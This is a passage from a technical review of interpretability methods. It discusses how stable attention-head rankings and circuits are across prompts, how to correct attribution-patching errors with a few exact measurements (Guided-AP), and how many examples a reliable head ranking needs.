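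When prompts depend on different heads, their average scores may not describe any single prompt. Suppose heads A and B have effects of 10 and 4 on one template and no effect on another, where heads C and D have effects of 9 and 5. With equal numbers of both templates, the averages for A, B, C and D are 5, 2, 4.5 and 2.5, so the top two heads are A and C. That pair includes only one of the two heads that matter on each template. The result is still stable under resampling, because any large sample with the same mix of templates gives the same top two.

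This may explain why paraphrased datasets gave such similar circuits in the earlier experiments. If each dataset contained a similar mix of sentence patterns, the averages would agree even though the circuits for single prompts differed.

A circuit found on one prompt can favor the wrong answer on another. Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on a prompt beginning "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one, but the circuit from the first prompt gave the wrong form 22 points more. Using the second prompt's circuit on the first prompt did much less harm, reducing the right form's lead from 35 points to 26. They chose this single pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

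Training models with most of their weights set to zero makes circuits smaller, but it didn't solve the problem. As the models became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may therefore have used the same components for different templates without using the same method.

### Errors that survive averaging

When researchers average gradient estimates and exact effects over the same prompts, any difference between the two averages comes from the approximation rather than the choice of prompts. This applies to the prompt-averaged head rankings that Zhang and Wang compared with activation patching.

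*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* shows that much of this error is predictable. Zhang and colleagues examined every attention head in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks. After averaging over 100 prompts, the errors for different heads mostly had the same sign. The absolute value of their sum was 81% to 96% of the sum of their absolute values. Independent errors of equal size would largely cancel across about a thousand heads. However, a few heads with very large errors could also produce a high figure, and in a separate test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

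The errors also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues split 50 prompts into halves and compared the errors of the heads they had patched in both. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.81. Their method, Guided-AP, uses this to correct average effects:

1. Compute attribution patching estimates for every head on 50 calibration prompts.
2. Go through the prompts in turn, each time patching the head with the largest estimate that hasn't yet had an exact measurement on that prompt. Stop after 1,600 measurements, or 32 per prompt.
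3. For each head, subtract the estimate from the exact effect wherever both are available, and average these errors.
4. On new prompts, average the head's estimates and add its average error. Leave the estimates for all other heads as they are.

For Qwen3-8B, the 1,600 measurements are under 3% of the 57,600 needed to patch every head on every calibration prompt. The table shows how the correction changed the error in the average effects on 100 new prompts.

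| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | −75% | −79% |
| Subject-verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| Names | +5% | +52% |

On factual completion, the correction removed most of the error although it covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. The subject-verb improvements are not statistically established. On the names task, the correction made the Qwen2.5 estimates much worse.

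Step 2 is a likely cause of that failure. The program measures a head only on prompts where the head's estimate is large, and the errors there may not be typical. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 too low on the fifth of prompts where it is large, and right on the others. The average error over all prompts is then 0.1. A program that measures only that fifth adds a correction of 0.5 to every prompt, which leaves an average error of 0.4 in the other direction. In general, a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Choosing the calibration measurements at random would avoid this, but would use more of them on heads with little effect.

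When Zhang and colleagues used the same 1,600 measurements without the gradient, as direct estimates of each head's average effect, the error was 5.8 to 14.9 times larger than with the correction. Where the correction helped, it became a better use of compute than patching more heads only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

Guided-AP also has a version for a single prompt. It divides the components into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates, patches 64 components spread evenly over the groups, and adds the median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses another 192 measurements to check the components with the largest estimates. For the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, the error was 17% to 26% lower than when checking only the largest estimates for the same computing time.

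Adding the same number to every unchecked estimate can't change their order, though it can change which are largest in absolute value. The version for many prompts can reorder heads, but Zhang and colleagues did not establish that it identifies more of the ten most important heads. The evidence for Guided-AP is therefore stronger for estimating the size of effects than for correcting a ranking.

### Why whole heads may be steadier than edges

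The instability that Méloux and colleagues found in sets of edges may not apply to rankings of heads. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges but only 144 heads, so many more edges are likely to have scores close to any cutoff. If two edges have true scores of 1.00 and 0.98, and each estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimates will rank them in the wrong order 39% of the time. When the cutoff falls between the two edges, switching their order changes the circuit.

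A head's score also combines the effects of many edges. If a head has 25 outgoing edges with equal effects and independent noise of equal size, the total effect is 25 times that of one edge, while the noise is 5 times as large. This improvement in the ratio of effect to noise disappears if the edges' effects cancel or their noise is perfectly correlated.

The selection step adds its own instability. Circuit-finding programs usually remove edges that no longer connect to anything, so losing one edge can remove others. A rank correlation over all heads changes gradually because it has no cutoff.

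*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) used exact patching to measure the effects of 42 components four times, each time assigning the contrasting inputs at random. The number of components with a statistically significant effect ranged from 15 to 23, and only 14 were significant all four times. Ten of the twelve unstable results were for single heads with tiny effects, while the results for whole blocks were stable. If larger units generally give more stable results, heads should be steadier than edges, but heads with very small effects will still be hard to rank.

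### How many examples a head ranking needs

A small sample can be enough to rank heads on narrow tasks where a few heads dominate. *HydraHead* (2026), which presents a method for making attention more efficient, ranked 448 heads by exact patching. The ranking from six samples had a rank correlation of about 0.92 with the ranking from 32. If the 32 samples included the six, that correlation is somewhat too high.

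Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, ranked the 1,600 heads of Qwen3-14B by their role in assigning diagnosis codes to hospital records, and used first-order estimates to choose heads for exact ablation. Two halves of a set of 94 patients gave the same top 8 heads and shared 36 or 37 of the top 40. The rank correlation over all heads was mostly between 0.82 and 0.94, but fell to 0.63 where the lower part of the ranking was largely noise. Each patient's record involves many decisions, so each half provides far more than 47 examples. Saha Roy also reports that the first-order estimates were only moderately faithful to the exact effects, which is consistent with low noise and some bias.

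Part of this stability can come from heads that matter whatever the task. At positions where the model was making no coding decision, Saha Roy's procedure still found 309 heads with significant positive effects and 282 with significant negative ones. Saha Roy subtracted this baseline to produce the published rankings. Without such a step, two samples could agree on the top heads even if none of those heads were specific to the task.

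Head rankings on ordinary text can be much noisier, even with exact interventions. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) removed the part of each head's output parallel to the head's value vector for the current token. They measured the change in loss on two sets of 64 documents, with 128 tokens per document. The rank correlation between the head scores from the two sets was 0.80 for GPT-2, 0.42 for Pythia-160M and 0.53 for Pythia-410M. Removing a whole head usually has a larger effect and might give steadier results, as in Huang's ablations on a copying task.

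A split like this can also predict how much more data a ranking needs. If two samples of a given size correlate at $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the correlation between two samples $k$ times as large:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For Pythia-160M, raising the correlation from 0.42 to 0.8 requires $k \approx 5.5$, or roughly 350 documents in each sample. The formula was designed for ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for rank correlations. It also predicts agreement between two samples, which can approach 1 even when the score is biased.

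Pruning needs less precision, because only the heads near the cutoff can change the result. *STAT* (2024) selects heads to prune by factorizing matrices instead of computing gradients. Its pruned BERT model became more accurate as the number of examples increased to about 512, but improved very little after that. Kwon and colleagues typically use four times as many. Even a change at the cutoff may matter little. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selects eight heads by their attention weights. Changing the calibration sample typically replaced one head, and the scores of the old and new heads had a correlation of 0.80.
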